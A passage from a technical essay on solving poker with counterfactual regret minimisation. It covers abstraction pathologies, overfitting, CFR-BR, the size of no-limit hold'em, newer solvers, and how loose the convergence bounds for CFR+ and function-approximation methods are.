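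Match results were misleading in two cases, both after the group had changed its method of solving the game. Hyperborean 2009 used *strategy grafting*, which solves a large abstraction as a series of separate fragments. This allowed a much finer abstraction than the group could have solved in one piece, and Bowling and colleagues credit it with the better result against Cepheus. (The improvement over Hyperborean 2008 is 3.6 mbb/g, about as large as the combined uncertainty of the two matches.) But fragments solved separately are not guaranteed to form a strategy with low exploitability when joined. Exploitability rose sharply, and the group could not see this at the time because the fast best-response calculation did not exist until 2011.

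The 2012 strategy, by contrast, was almost three times less exploitable than Hyperborean 2011 but did no better against Cepheus. Hyperborean's 1.2 mbb/g advantage is well within the margin of error.

The same gap appeared among programs from different teams in the 2010 competition. Johanson and colleagues measured seven of the entries, with permission. Rockhopper, which ranked first in the event they report, had an exploitability of 300 mbb/g, more than twice the Alberta entry's 135, but the Alberta entry lost to it by only 3 ± 2 mbb/g. PULPO had an exploitability of 399 mbb/g, lost to Rockhopper by 9 ± 2 mbb/g, and won a separate event that rewarded total winnings. Its designers had accepted a weaker worst case in return for better results against weak opponents. Low exploitability brought little advantage among programs that nobody was trying to exploit systematically.

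### Matches against people

Polaris narrowly lost to professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008. Yet a perfect opponent would have won 235 mbb/g from it in the 2008 match, nearly five times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. A program could therefore beat strong humans and still be highly exploitable in the same game.

The results of the visitors who played Cepheus online are even less informative about exploitability. The regular players, grouped into fifths from lowest-ranked to highest, lost 225, 195, 119, 106 and 87 mbb/g on average. Even the top fifth lost more than any of the older programs did, including PsOpti4, presumably because the visitors made more mistakes.

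The ranking was also rough because it used an average of only about 1,075 hands per player. A player's average result over that many hands has a standard error of about 150 mbb/g, which is larger than the gap between the top and bottom groups. Many strong players must have landed in lower groups and many lucky ones in the top group, so the best individuals probably did better than the top group's average.

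There is also little evidence about who the visitors were. The site recorded 39,564 usernames, and only 7,878 completed a 100-hand match. Even a long match against a known expert would have tested very little of the strategy, because a few thousand hands reach almost none of its decision points.

### How a finer abstraction can do harm

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that a finer abstraction can give a more exploitable strategy, even though it is closer to the real game. One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d at the same time, and the entries are what the row player wins.

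| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the row player chooses B. The row player then wins an average of 7 against a, $2+8p$ against b, $8-3p$ against c and $6p$ against d. In the full game, the smallest of these four averages is highest at $p=8/9$, where the lines for c and d cross. The value of the game is therefore 16/3, or about 5.33.

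Now suppose a researcher solves a coarser game in which the column player has only a and b. The row player can win 7 with any $p$ of at least 5/8, so all of these strategies are equilibria of the coarser game. The worst of them in the full game, $p=5/8$, wins only $6p=3.75$ against d, so its exploitability is about 1.58. Another of them, $p=8/9$, has an exploitability of zero.

The researcher then refines the game by giving c back to the column player. The row player's best strategy moves to the point where the lines for b and c cross, at $p=6/11$. Against d it wins only 36/11, or about 3.27, so its exploitability is about 2.06, which is worse than that of every equilibrium of the coarser game. Choosing B often is a good defence against d, but in the refined game the column player still can't play d and can now punish B with c, so the row player chooses B less often than the real game requires.

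Refining the solver's own side can do harm for a similar reason: the solution may use the extra options to exploit a limitation that real opponents don't have. If the row player has only B and the column player has only c, the solution is to play B, which wins at least 5 in the full game. If the row player also gets A, the solution switches to A, which wins 8 against c. But A may win nothing in the full game, where the column player isn't limited to c.

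Waugh and colleagues found the same effect in Leduc hold'em with ordinary kinds of abstraction. They measured the exploitability of the first player's strategy in thousandths of a small bet per hand. In the coarser of two abstractions, both players could tell a king from the other cards but not a jack from a queen. In the finer one, they could tell all three ranks apart. In both, a player learned only whether the community card paired their own. Exploitability was 272.2 with the coarser abstraction and 359.9 with the finer one. An abstract game may have many equilibria, but the solver's choice among them does not explain the increase, because even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game was at 357.7.

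Merging bet sizes in a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em had equally unpredictable effects. When the abstraction allowed only all-in bets, exploitability was 238.0. Adding a pot-sized bet raised it to 373.3, adding a double-pot bet lowered it to 255.4, and adding a half-pot bet lowered it to 94.0. The three refinements together reduced exploitability, but a researcher with the resources for only the first would have done better without it.

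Waugh and colleagues expected such pathologies to be common in larger poker games. Two years later, Johanson and colleagues were able to check this in limit hold'em. They tried four ways of building abstractions, at sizes up to several hundred million information sets, and in all four, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies, though the gains diminished. Only two of their comparisons were strict refinements, in which the finer abstraction keeps every distinction of the coarser one, and exploitability fell in both. These results don't rule out pathologies at other sizes or with other groupings, but in practice, using more computation on larger abstractions of limit hold'em reduced exploitability quite reliably.

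### Solving one abstraction for longer

More computation can also be used to solve the same abstraction more precisely, but the results were worse. Johanson and colleagues ran CFR on two abstractions of equal size and measured exploitability in the full game as it ran. Full-game exploitability dropped quickly at first and then rose slowly, even though exploitability within the abstract game kept falling. They call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

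The group's next paper, *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012), used the same two abstractions, each with 57 million information sets. In the abstraction with perfect recall, exploitability fell to a low of 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then rose 10% to 305. In the one with imperfect recall, it fell to a low of 241 within the first hour, then rose 20% to 289. Both increases came from continuing the same kind of computation that had first reduced exploitability.

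The matrix game suggests that this happens because each abstract player adjusts to an opponent who can't tell the hands in a bucket apart. A rough solution captures the broad features that the abstract game shares with the real one, and a more exact solution probably also fits that opponent's limitations. Cepheus was not at risk of this because the group trained and measured it in the same game.

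The strategies in Polaris 2008 that were computed for games with altered payoffs also fit this explanation. In one such game, the winner of a pot received 7% extra. The alterations were meant to make the program more aggressive, but Johanson and colleagues found that these strategies were also slightly less exploitable in the real game than strategies computed for the true payoffs with the same abstraction (227 against 235 mbb/g for the 7% bonus). An exact equilibrium of the abstract game was evidently not a particularly good choice among the strategies that the abstraction allowed. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have masked some errors of the abstraction, but they leave the effect unexplained.

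The rise after the low point is small compared with the initial fall, and stopping early would have avoided it. But knowing when to stop requires measuring exploitability in the full game, which is possible in limit hold'em but generally isn't in larger games.

### Training against a best response

Waugh and colleagues had proved that refining a player's abstraction can never make the resulting strategy more exploitable if the opponent has no abstraction. Solving such a game picks the strategy with the best worst case among those the player's abstraction can express. A finer abstraction can express all of the old strategies and some new ones, so the best worst case can't get worse.

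They thought this infeasible for large games, since the opponent's side alone needs a table for the full game. In limit hold'em, CFR would have needed about 140 terabytes for that table. The 2012 paper by Johanson and colleagues introduced *CFR-BR*, an algorithm that avoids the need for it. One player updates an abstracted strategy with CFR. The other uses no abstraction and plays a best response to the current strategy in each iteration. A best response never has positive regret, so the link between low regret and low exploitability still holds, and the first player's average strategy approaches the least exploitable one that the abstraction allows.

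Computing a complete best response in every iteration would have been too slow, since each takes 76 days of processor time. CFR-BR therefore divides the game into two parts, and in the version that worked best, the program keeps an ordinary table of regrets for the opponent in the first two betting rounds. In each iteration it draws one set of four community cards at random, computes the opponent's best response for the last two rounds with those cards, uses it to update the first player's strategy, and then discards it. The opponent's side then needs only about 1 gigabyte of memory on a 48-core computer.

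The group could now separate two sources of exploitability. The first is the abstraction itself, measured by the exploitability of the best strategy it can express. The second is the usual training, which adds exploitability by solving for an equilibrium against an opponent who is also abstracted. The table gives both amounts in mbb/g. Its first two rows are for a game similar to the first two rounds of limit hold'em.

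| Abstraction | Information sets | Usual training | Opponent not abstracted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round game, perfect recall | 1,790 | 143.9 | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| Two-round game, imperfect recall | 41,000 | 102.9 | 25.4 | 77.5 |
| Limit hold'em, perfect recall | 57 million | 305.0 | 92.6 | 212.4 |
| Limit hold'em, imperfect recall | 57 million | 289.3 | 60.7 | 228.6 |
| Limit hold'em, Hyperborean 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104.4 | 41.2 | 63.2 |

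The fourth column gives an upper estimate of the exploitability caused by the representation, because longer training might have lowered it further. For the Hyperborean 2011 abstraction, Bowling and colleagues later gave 106.0 and 37.1 instead of 104.4 and 41.2. By their figures, at most 37 mbb/g of Hyperborean's exploitability came from the coarseness of its representation, and at least 69, or about two thirds, came from how the group trained it.

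An even clearer case comes from Leduc hold'em, which Waugh and colleagues solved with no abstraction for the first player and the three-rank abstraction for the opponent. The first player's table could have held an exact equilibrium strategy, so its representation did not force it to be exploitable, but the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 491.0. When they instead left the opponent unrestricted and abstracted the first player so coarsely that it could not see its own card before the community card arrived, exploitability was 219.3, less than half as high.

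The objective also mattered more than size in some comparisons between programs. In the 2012 paper, CFR-BR applied to an abstraction with only 96,056 information sets produced a strategy that fit on a floppy disk and had an exploitability of 218 mbb/g. The ordinary equilibrium strategy in Polaris 2008 had 266 million information sets and an exploitability of 235 mbb/g.

In matches, CFR-BR strategies lost to CFR strategies from the same abstraction by about 17 to 26 mbb/g. This was expected because an equilibrium strategy of the abstract game can't lose on average to any other strategy in that abstraction. The CFR-BR strategies also lost more than the CFR strategies did to Hyperborean 2011, which used an abstraction 100 times larger. A team that chose its programs by playing them against each other would therefore have rejected the CFR-BR strategies, even though they were less exploitable.

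These measurements give mixed support to the inference from limit hold'em. A coarse representation did limit how far exploitability could fall. In the two abstractions with 57 million information sets, CFR-BR had almost stopped improving at about 93 and 61 mbb/g, and more computation on them would have achieved little. But the limit was much lower than the exploitability of the programs of the time suggested, and a larger abstraction lowered it further. The programs stayed well above the limit because they trained against opponents with the same blind spots. A neural network trained by self-play also faces an opponent that shares its blind spots, though these needn't resemble those of a fixed set of buckets.

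### Error bounds and newer abstractions

In principle, a theorem that limits how exploitable an abstract solution can be could replace measurement. *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) reviews earlier bounds in which the error grows with the number of information sets, with the height of the game tree, or only with the difference between the payoffs of merged situations. All of these bounds assume that merged situations have matching histories of decisions, which isn't true of the best abstractions in practical use. The paper's own main theorem drops this assumption and shows exactly where the error comes from. However, the result depends on the particular strategies, so it explains an error after the fact and doesn't give a general guarantee in advance.

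They also show why some assumption of this kind is necessary. In their example, player 2 sometimes has to choose left or right at one of two information sets. Each set contains one deal in which left wins 1 and right loses 1, and one deal in which the reverse is true. The two sets have identical payoffs, so merging them introduces exactly zero payoff error. But player 1, who knows the deal, can end the game before player 2 acts. Small side payments lead player 1 to let through only the left-winning deal at the first set and only the right-winning deal at the second. A player 2 who can't tell the sets apart faces an even chance and can do no better than guess. In the original game, player 2 sees which set it is and wins every time. Being able to tell the sets apart gains player 2 an average of 1/2 per game. Player 1's strategy therefore becomes exploitable, even though the abstraction restricts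 only player 2. Which distinctions matter depends on how the opponent plays, so comparing payoffs isn't enough to identify them.

Recent measurements of abstraction agree with the older ones on the main points. In *KrwEmd*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how much worse strategies get when the abstraction forgets earlier rounds. Texas hold'em has about 2.4 billion essentially different card situations in the last round, but methods that consider only a hand's current and future strength can sort them into at most 20,687 groups. The group designed an abstraction that also uses the hand's strength in earlier rounds and tested it in Numeral211 hold'em, a game with 40 cards and three betting rounds that is small enough to measure exploitability exactly. With equal numbers of buckets, the new abstraction gave less exploitable strategies than the standard methods. When Fu and colleagues abstracted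 both players, all the bucketing methods overfitted, as in limit hold'em. They saw no sign of pathologies, since the methods ranked in the same order whether or not the opponent was abstracted.

How a program groups hands can matter more than how many groups it uses. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) reports exploitability for a form of no-limit hold'em with two boards of community cards, presumably for restricted situations, since the whole game is too large for an exact calculation. With the best grouping method, going from 20 groups to 200 reduced exploitability by a factor of about 30. Another method ranks hands on a single scale, which can't describe a hand that is strong on one board and weak on the other. With that method, the same increase reduced exploitability by a factor of about 4, and the strategy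 with 200 groups was still twice as exploitable as the best method's strategy with 20.

Other researchers have moved away from groups designed by people. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) adapts methods from language processing to build abstractions without knowledge of the game, though it warns that a finer abstraction can still increase exploitability. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) represents information sets as lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and uses them to combine grouping and solving in one algorithm. It reports better results in Numeral211 hold'em than with three methods that sort hands into buckets.

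A learned abstraction can also lose very little. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) trained a model to group information sets, solved the resulting games with CFR+ and measured exploitability in the original games. In Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, the learned abstraction reproduced the game's structure once it had enough capacity. In Oshi-Zumo, another bidding game, up to 625 information sets can share the same public situation, and the results suggest that a player hardly needs to tell them apart. How much exploitability a limited representation adds therefore depends on the game as well as on the number of parameters, and a game with far more decision points than a program can store separately might still have a good strategy simple enough to represent.

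## Whether the same computation could be repeated in larger games

The Alberta group stored an entry for every information set in limit hold'em and updated all of them 1,579 times. Whether anyone could do the same in a larger game depends first on how many information sets that game has.

### What the size figures count

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts limit hold'em at about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, heads-up no-limit hold'em at about 10<sup>160</sup> and Go at about 10<sup>170</sup>. *DeepStack*, which describes a no-limit program of the same name, gives nearly identical figures. In poker, each decision point is an information set, which includes the betting that led to it. In Go nothing is hidden, so every position is its own decision point. The Go figure is presumably the number of legal board positions, regardless of the moves that led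 to them. Marking each of the 361 points as black, white or empty gives 3<sup>361</sup>, or about 10<sup>172</sup>, arrangements, but many of them are illegal.

The poker figures come from *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013). The count for limit hold'em can be done by hand. By the last round, there are 56,189,515,200 ways to deal the cards that one player sees. The betting can get through the first three rounds in 7, 9 and 9 ways respectively, and the last round has 10 points at which a player must act. Multiplying these numbers gives 3.186 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets, which is 99.8% of the game's total.

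This doesn't work in no-limit hold'em, because earlier bets determine how much money is left for later ones. Johanson's program instead counts the ways of reaching each combination of remaining money and bet to be answered. Betting sequences that reach the same combination allow the same bets from then on, so the program doesn't need to follow each one separately. For the largest game, it used about 400 million counters and took nearly two days.

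The Annual Computer Poker Competition has used three versions of no-limit hold'em. The table gives Johanson's counts of their information sets, after merging those that differ only by suit. The last column, calculated from these counts, gives the storage each version would need if every information set took up 0.87 bytes, the average in the final compressed table for limit hold'em, which occupied 10.9 TiB.

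| Game | Betting sequences | Information sets | Bytes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | 6,378 | 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| No-limit, $400 each, $2 big blind | 2.5 × 10<sup>37</sup> | 6.0 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 5.2 × 10<sup>46</sup> |
| No-limit, $1,000 each, $2 big blind | 1.3 × 10<sup>62</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>71</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>71</sup> |
| No-limit, $20,000 each, $100 big blind | 1.1 × 10<sup>151</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>160</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>160</sup> |

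The cards are the same in all four games, so the whole difference in size comes from the betting.

### Storage and time

A table for the largest no-limit game would need about 10<sup>80</sup> bytes for each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Even the smallest no-limit game would need about 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> times as much space as limit hold'em did.

These estimates already include the savings that made solving limit hold'em possible. Merging suits reduced the number of information sets by a factor of 23, and it does the same in no-limit hold'em. Compression reduced the stored regrets by a factor of about 12, and leaving out the average strategy, which Cepheus doesn't use, saves another factor of 2. Together these savings come to a factor of about 550, which is less than three orders of magnitude, while the largest no-limit game is 147 orders of magnitude larger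 than limit hold'em.

In 2013, Johanson calculated that a standard version of CFR would need 523 terabytes of memory to solve limit hold'em. He called this intractable with conventional hardware, though conceivable in time. The group published its solution less than two years later. This seems to be weak evidence against pessimism about larger games, because the group only had to reduce the storage by a factor of about 48.

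For the largest no-limit game, storage would have to double about 489 times. At one doubling every two years, that would take nearly a thousand years, and the supply of atoms to build with would run out long before then. Computing time grows in the same way, so with as many iterations as Cepheus needed, its 900 core-years would become about 2 × 10<sup>150</sup> core-years.

### Solvers since 2015

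Researchers have since found better rules for updating regrets. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced *Discounted CFR*, which gradually reduces the weight of old results. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) explains that in iteration $t$ it multiplies positive regrets by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$ and negative ones by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$. CFR+ is the extreme case, in which positive regrets stay the same and negative ones become zero. The recommended settings, $\alpha=1.5$ and $\beta=0$, halve negative regrets in each iteration. In the earlier example, where folding had a regret of −300, the program would start folding again after 5 updates late in a run, compared with 35 under ordinary CFR.

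*Predictive CFR+* also estimates the next iteration's values, usually by reusing the last iteration's, and adjusts the strategy in advance. Kim and Sandholm report that discounted CFR with these settings consistently outperforms CFR+ in practice, and predictive CFR+ tends to do best in most applications.

It is less clear how much either would help in limit hold'em. The speed of CFR+ varied widely between poker games in Burch's tests. The new methods may also need more space, because Discounted CFR keeps negative numbers where CFR+ would store zeros, which are easy to compress, and predictive CFR+ has to store its predictions.

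Other work has made each iteration faster by using graphics processors (GPUs). Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as a series of matrix operations, which GPUs do well. On a version of Battleship with about 50 million nodes, their program ran thousands of times faster than OpenSpiel's C++ implementation on an ordinary processor, though in the tiny game of Kuhn poker it was about 360 times slower. They acknowledge that comparing a GPU with an ordinary processor may not be entirely fair. In *GPU-CFR*, Li and Huang (2026) report a speedup of 30 to 80 times over that method. Their program works out the structure of the game once, in advance, so that only the numbers change from one iteration to the next.

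Neither program does much to reduce storage. Kim and Sandholm write that their framework "does not necessarily increase the size of the game that can be solved", and its memory use grows in proportion to the size of the game. The largest game in Li and Huang's main benchmark has 275,983 information sets, and limit hold'em has about 50 million times as many. Their program uses about 570 bytes per node of the game tree. At that rate, limit hold'em would fill the memory of about two billion of the 80-gigabyte GPUs they used, or around a hundred million after merging hands that are equivalent except for their suits.

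No one seems to have solved limit hold'em again since 2015. Li and Huang's September 2026 review of the field credits only the 2015 computation. Limit hold'em therefore probably remains the largest game with hidden information that anyone has solved to a measured exploitability. Repeating the computation should be much easier now, since 11 TiB is no longer an unusual amount of storage, and Kim and Sandholm point out that their method could be combined with the way the Alberta group divided the game between computers. But solving limit hold'em with less computation would not bring a solution of no-limit hold'em noticeably closer.

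### Why a proof in Othello could skip most of the game

Othello has about 10<sup>28</sup> possible positions, far more than limit hold'em has states, but Takizawa (2023) showed in *Othello is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. According to Takizawa, the last comparable game to be solved was checkers, which is much smaller than Othello.

The proof relied on *alpha-beta search*, which skips moves that can't affect the answer. Suppose a player has three moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. The search finds that the first move guarantees at least a draw. It then finds that the opponent's first reply to the second move wins for the opponent. The player already has a better move, so the other two replies don't matter. If the same happens with the third move, the search has examined five of the nine outcomes. In longer games it can skip a much larger share. If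 it always tries the best move first, it examines only about the square root of the total number of outcomes.

Takizawa used a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the values of about 3 million positions that can arise after ten moves. From these he selected 2,587 that would prove the draw if the estimates were right. To confirm these estimates, he solved about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares. The searches visited about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions in all, or one for every 6.6 billion in the game. At the search speed Takizawa gives, the searches would take about 1,300 core-years on 3 GHz processors, not much more than the 900 for limit hold'em.

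The shortcut works because an Othello position has a fixed value. One winning reply refutes a move, whatever happens elsewhere in the game. In poker, a bluff can be worth making even though a call would beat it, because its value depends on how often the opponent calls. A good opponent decides this partly by how often the player makes the same bet with strong hands. Those hands belong to other information sets, whose strategies are also still changing, so CFR+ can't finish one part of the game and never revisit it. Li and Huang mention variants of CFR that skip unpromising branches, but these still have to return to a branch if changes elsewhere might make it worthwhile.

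*DeepStack* describes games with hidden information as requiring more complex reasoning than games of similar size without it. Counts of decision points are therefore misleading when comparing Go with no-limit hold'em, since Go at least allows a proof that examines only some of its positions. But even if a proof had to examine only the square root of Go's 10<sup>170</sup> positions, that would leave 10<sup>85</sup>, still too many to examine. Takizawa suggests that chess, whose size Johanson gives as 10<sup>47</sup>, might be solved next, though perhaps only after theoretical breakthroughs.

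### Large games with short strategies

The arithmetic so far rules out a table but not a good strategy, which can be much simpler than the game. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 100 heaps of up to 99 objects each, there are 10<sup>200</sup> positions, far more than in Go. But a perfect player only has to write the heap sizes in binary and move so that every column contains an even number of ones. (If every column already does, any move loses against perfect play.) Function approximation relies on games such as poker and Go also having good strategies that are much simpler than the game, if less tidy than the rule for Nim.

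Counting information sets makes no-limit hold'em look bigger than it is. Players start with 200 big blinds in both the first and third no-limit games in the table. The only difference is that one uses units of money 50 times finer relative to the blinds, which multiplies the number of information sets by about 5 × 10<sup>113</sup>. Johanson doubts that a player with $20,000 would gain much from being able to tell a $99 bet from a $101 bet. Timbers and colleagues used a version in which players can only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. It has 4.42 × 10<sup>13</sup> information sets, about as many as limit hold'em. Solving a game of that size is feasible, but in full no-limit hold'em the solution may be exploitable by someone who makes other bets.

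Brown and Sandholm's algorithm in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* starts with a few bet sizes and adds others while the computation is running, instead of fixing them all in advance. When it adds a bet, it treats the bet as if it had been available from the start but never used. It then runs CFR on a small auxiliary game to work out how the opponent could have responded to the bet, and gives earlier iterations less weight if the bet's regret is too high. They prove that this can approach an equilibrium of the full game, even if the game is infinite. In their experiments, it could do better at every stage than a fixed choice of bets.

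This is a counterexample to the idea that a game's size alone makes low exploitability impossible. However, the proof concerns the limit as the number of bets grows. It doesn't show that a manageable number of bets would be enough for an exploitability of, say, 1 mbb/g in no-limit hold'em. Each added bet also requires table entries for itself and for everything that can follow it.

Limit hold'em provides some evidence about how regular good play is. Similar hands tend to have similar regrets, which is why the table of regrets compressed so well. The average strategy compressed even better, by a factor of 28, to about 3 bits per information set. CFR-BR also produced a fairly good strategy, with an exploitability of about 61 mbb/g, using only one entry for every 240,000 information sets in the game.

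But nobody showed that a strategy this small could get near 1 mbb/g. The Alberta group had no reason to look for the shortest description, so 3 bits per information set is an upper limit on what was needed. A neural network might find regularities that sorting and bucketing missed.

No-limit hold'em would also need to have far more regularity. For a strategy for the largest version to fit in the space that Cepheus's regrets took up, each bit would have to cover about 3 × 10<sup>146</sup> information sets. Limit hold'em can't show whether this is plausible, because the group exploited similarities between cards, while the extra size of no-limit hold'em comes entirely from the betting. Bets in limit hold'em have fixed sizes, so the game can't be used to test whether a response to one size also works for another.

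In Go, there is even less reason to assume that similar situations call for similar play, as a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. In Othello, all 2,587 of the estimates that Takizawa chose for the proof were correct, even though Edax had produced most of them with a short search. But some later positions that looked clearly won or lost took a very long time to solve. Takizawa suggests that Edax's evaluation function may have large, systematic errors in positions that are unlikely to occur in real games. He concludes that a proof can't leave out positions that look one-sided, however large the estimated advantage.

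## What the theorems promise with and without approximation

A theorem might bound a program's exploitability even in a game that nobody can solve or compute a best response in. Researchers have proved such bounds for CFR+ and for several methods that use neural networks. Limit hold'em has both a proven bound and an exact measurement of exploitability, so comparing the two shows how informative such a bound can be.

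### The guarantee for CFR+

Tammelin and colleagues proved a limit on the exploitability of the average strategies that CFR+ has produced after $T$ iterations. Neither player can gain more than

$$\frac{2\,(|\mathcal I_1|+|\mathcal I_2|)\,L\,\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

by switching to a best response. Here $|\mathcal I_1|$ and $|\mathcal I_2|$ are the numbers of information sets at which each player acts, $L$ is the largest possible difference between two results of a game for the same player, and $k$ is the largest number of actions at any information set.

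For limit hold'em, the two players have about 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> information sets between them, $k$ is 3 (fold, call or raise), and $T$ was 1,579. The value of $L$ follows from the betting rules. Each round allows at most four bets, counting the big blind as the first bet of the first round. A bet is worth one big blind in the first two rounds and two in the last two, so a player can put in at most 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 24 big blinds. The difference between winning and losing that much is 48. The limit is therefore

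$$\frac{2\times 1.38\times 10^{13}\times 48\times\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{1579}}\approx 5.8\times 10^{13}\ \text{big blinds per hand.}$$

This limit guarantees nothing, because nobody can lose more than 24 big blinds in a hand. The theorem limits the sum of both players' gains, and exploitability is the average over the two seats, so exploitability can be at most half the limit. Even half the limit is about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> times the measured figure of 0.986 mbb/g. At 61 minutes per iteration, CFR+ would have to run for about 10<sup>32</sup> years before the theorem guaranteed exploitability of at most 1 mbb/g.

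The limit is so loose mainly because the proof adds up a separate limit for each information set, as if the full 48 big blinds were at stake at every one in every hand. But a player sees a particular combination of seven cards in the last round only once in about 56 billion deals. CFR+'s counterfactual values already include this probability, so one can weight each information set by it.

The published theorem can be roughly improved because, for any one betting sequence, the probabilities of all the card combinations add up to 1. The 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> information sets therefore count as only 6,378, the number of betting sequences after which a player must act. This lowers the limit on exploitability by a factor of about two billion, to around 13,000 big blinds per hand, which is still more than 500 times the most a player can lose in a hand.

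The theorem also predicts the speed of convergence poorly. CFR+ has the same worst-case rate of convergence as ordinary CFR, but Tammelin and colleagues found that it converged much faster in practice. They ran both methods on ten random games in which each player chooses one of 1,000 options. CFR+ reached an average exploitability of 10<sup>−4</sup> after 331 iterations, whereas CFR had not reached it after 10,000. CFR+ reached 10<sup>−6</sup> by iteration 4,836. At the rate in the theorem, this further hundredfold reduction would have taken more than three million iterations.

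The theorem establishes that the exploitability of the average strategy approaches zero if CFR+ runs for long enough, but the Alberta group could not use it to determine whether 1,579 iterations were enough.

### Average strategies and current strategies

Nor does the theorem cover Cepheus, which plays the final current strategy and not the average.

A player's average strategy can be good while the current strategy is very bad. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both play rock in the first game, paper in the second and scissors in the third, and then repeat the cycle. Every game is a tie. Playing the same move every game would also have broken even over a full cycle, so neither player has any regret at the end of one. Each player's average strategy is then the equilibrium mixture, but the current strategy always loses to an opponent who knows which move comes next.

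The claim that Cepheus essentially solves the game rests on its measured exploitability, not on the proof, so an error in the proof does not undermine it. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) explains that Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm noticed the error. The proof relied on a standard result linking regret to exploitability. That result assumes that both players update at the same time, but in CFR+ they take turns.

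In the counterexample, players X and Y each choose 0 or 1, and X wins 1 from Y if both choose 1 and nothing otherwise. Both players alternate between 0 and 1. When X updates, the two current choices are always the same, so X appears to win half the time. X then switches, so when Y updates, the choices always differ and Y appears to lose nothing. Neither player has any regret. But each player's average strategy is an even mixture of 0 and 1. X can win half a unit per game against Y's mixture by always choosing 1, even though the value of the game is zero. The usual argument fails because the two players' regrets are computed from different pairs of strategies, so X's apparent winnings don't cancel Y's apparent losses.

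Burch and colleagues repaired the proof by showing that an update in CFR or CFR+ never makes a player's strategy worse against the opponent's current strategy. This rules out the counterexample, in which X switches from a winning choice to a losing one, and restores the original limit. The new proof also subtracts the average improvement per update from that limit, which partly explains why updating the players in turn works so well in practice.

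More recent theorems deal with the current strategy. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) studies a newer variant of the regret-matching rule in CFR+ and names two stronger properties in its title. *Constant regret* means that total regret stays below a fixed amount, so average regret shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. *Best-iterate convergence* means that at least one current strategy during the run comes close to an equilibrium without averaging.

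The results extend to CFR with alternating updates, but their constants depend on the size of the regrets when they first become positive. A faster rate would not have made the original guarantee useful for limit hold'em, because replacing $\sqrt{T}$ with $T$ alone would divide the bound by about 40 and leave it above 10<sup>12</sup> big blinds. A best-iterate guarantee also doesn't identify which strategy is good, so someone still has to measure the exploitability of the candidates.

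### What shared parameters do to a guarantee

Exploitability descent improves a strategy directly against a best response to it. Lockhart and colleagues proved that the tabular version produces an approximate equilibrium strategy at some point during training, and that the approximation improves with more iterations. This guarantee can be lost when a neural network replaces the table.

For strategies with shared parameters, their theorem guarantees only a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the worst case, though a very different setting might be much better. In games where both players see the whole situation, they prove that the method reaches an equilibrium if the strategy is a table and every state has at least some probability of occurring under all strategies. A network doesn't meet the first condition however long it trains, and more training doesn't automatically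 make rare states more likely.

Methods based on regret have more detailed guarantees. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (Waugh, Morrill and colleagues, 2014) replaces the table in CFR with a single *regressor*, a function trained to predict regrets from features of the situation and the action. In poker, these features might include the hand's strength and its chance of improving. In each iteration, the method trains the regressor on the regrets seen so far, uses the resulting estimates in the regret-matching rule, and adds the new regrets to the training data.

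D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, later tightened the limit on regret for this method. At a single decision point with $k$ actions, the average regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{4U^2(k-1)\,T+4U\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t},$$

where $U$ is the size of the largest payoff and $e_t$ is the total error in the estimates of the positive regrets in round $t$.

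If every $e_t$ is zero, the bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, as it does with a table. But $e_t$ is the error in *cumulative* regret, which can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so an estimate that is always off by the same percentage can have an ever larger error. If the error grows by $\delta$ per round, so that $e_t=\delta t$, the errors sum to about $\delta T^2/2$, and the bound approaches $\sqrt{2U\delta}$ instead of zero as $T$ grows.

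With two actions, a largest payoff of 1 and $\delta=0.01$, the limit behaves as follows.

| Rounds | Limit with exact regrets | Limit with estimated regrets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.141 |

After 10,000 rounds, more computation hardly improves the guarantee unless it also makes the estimates more accurate. The remaining limit scales with the square root of $\delta$, so making it ten times smaller requires a $\delta$ a hundred times smaller.

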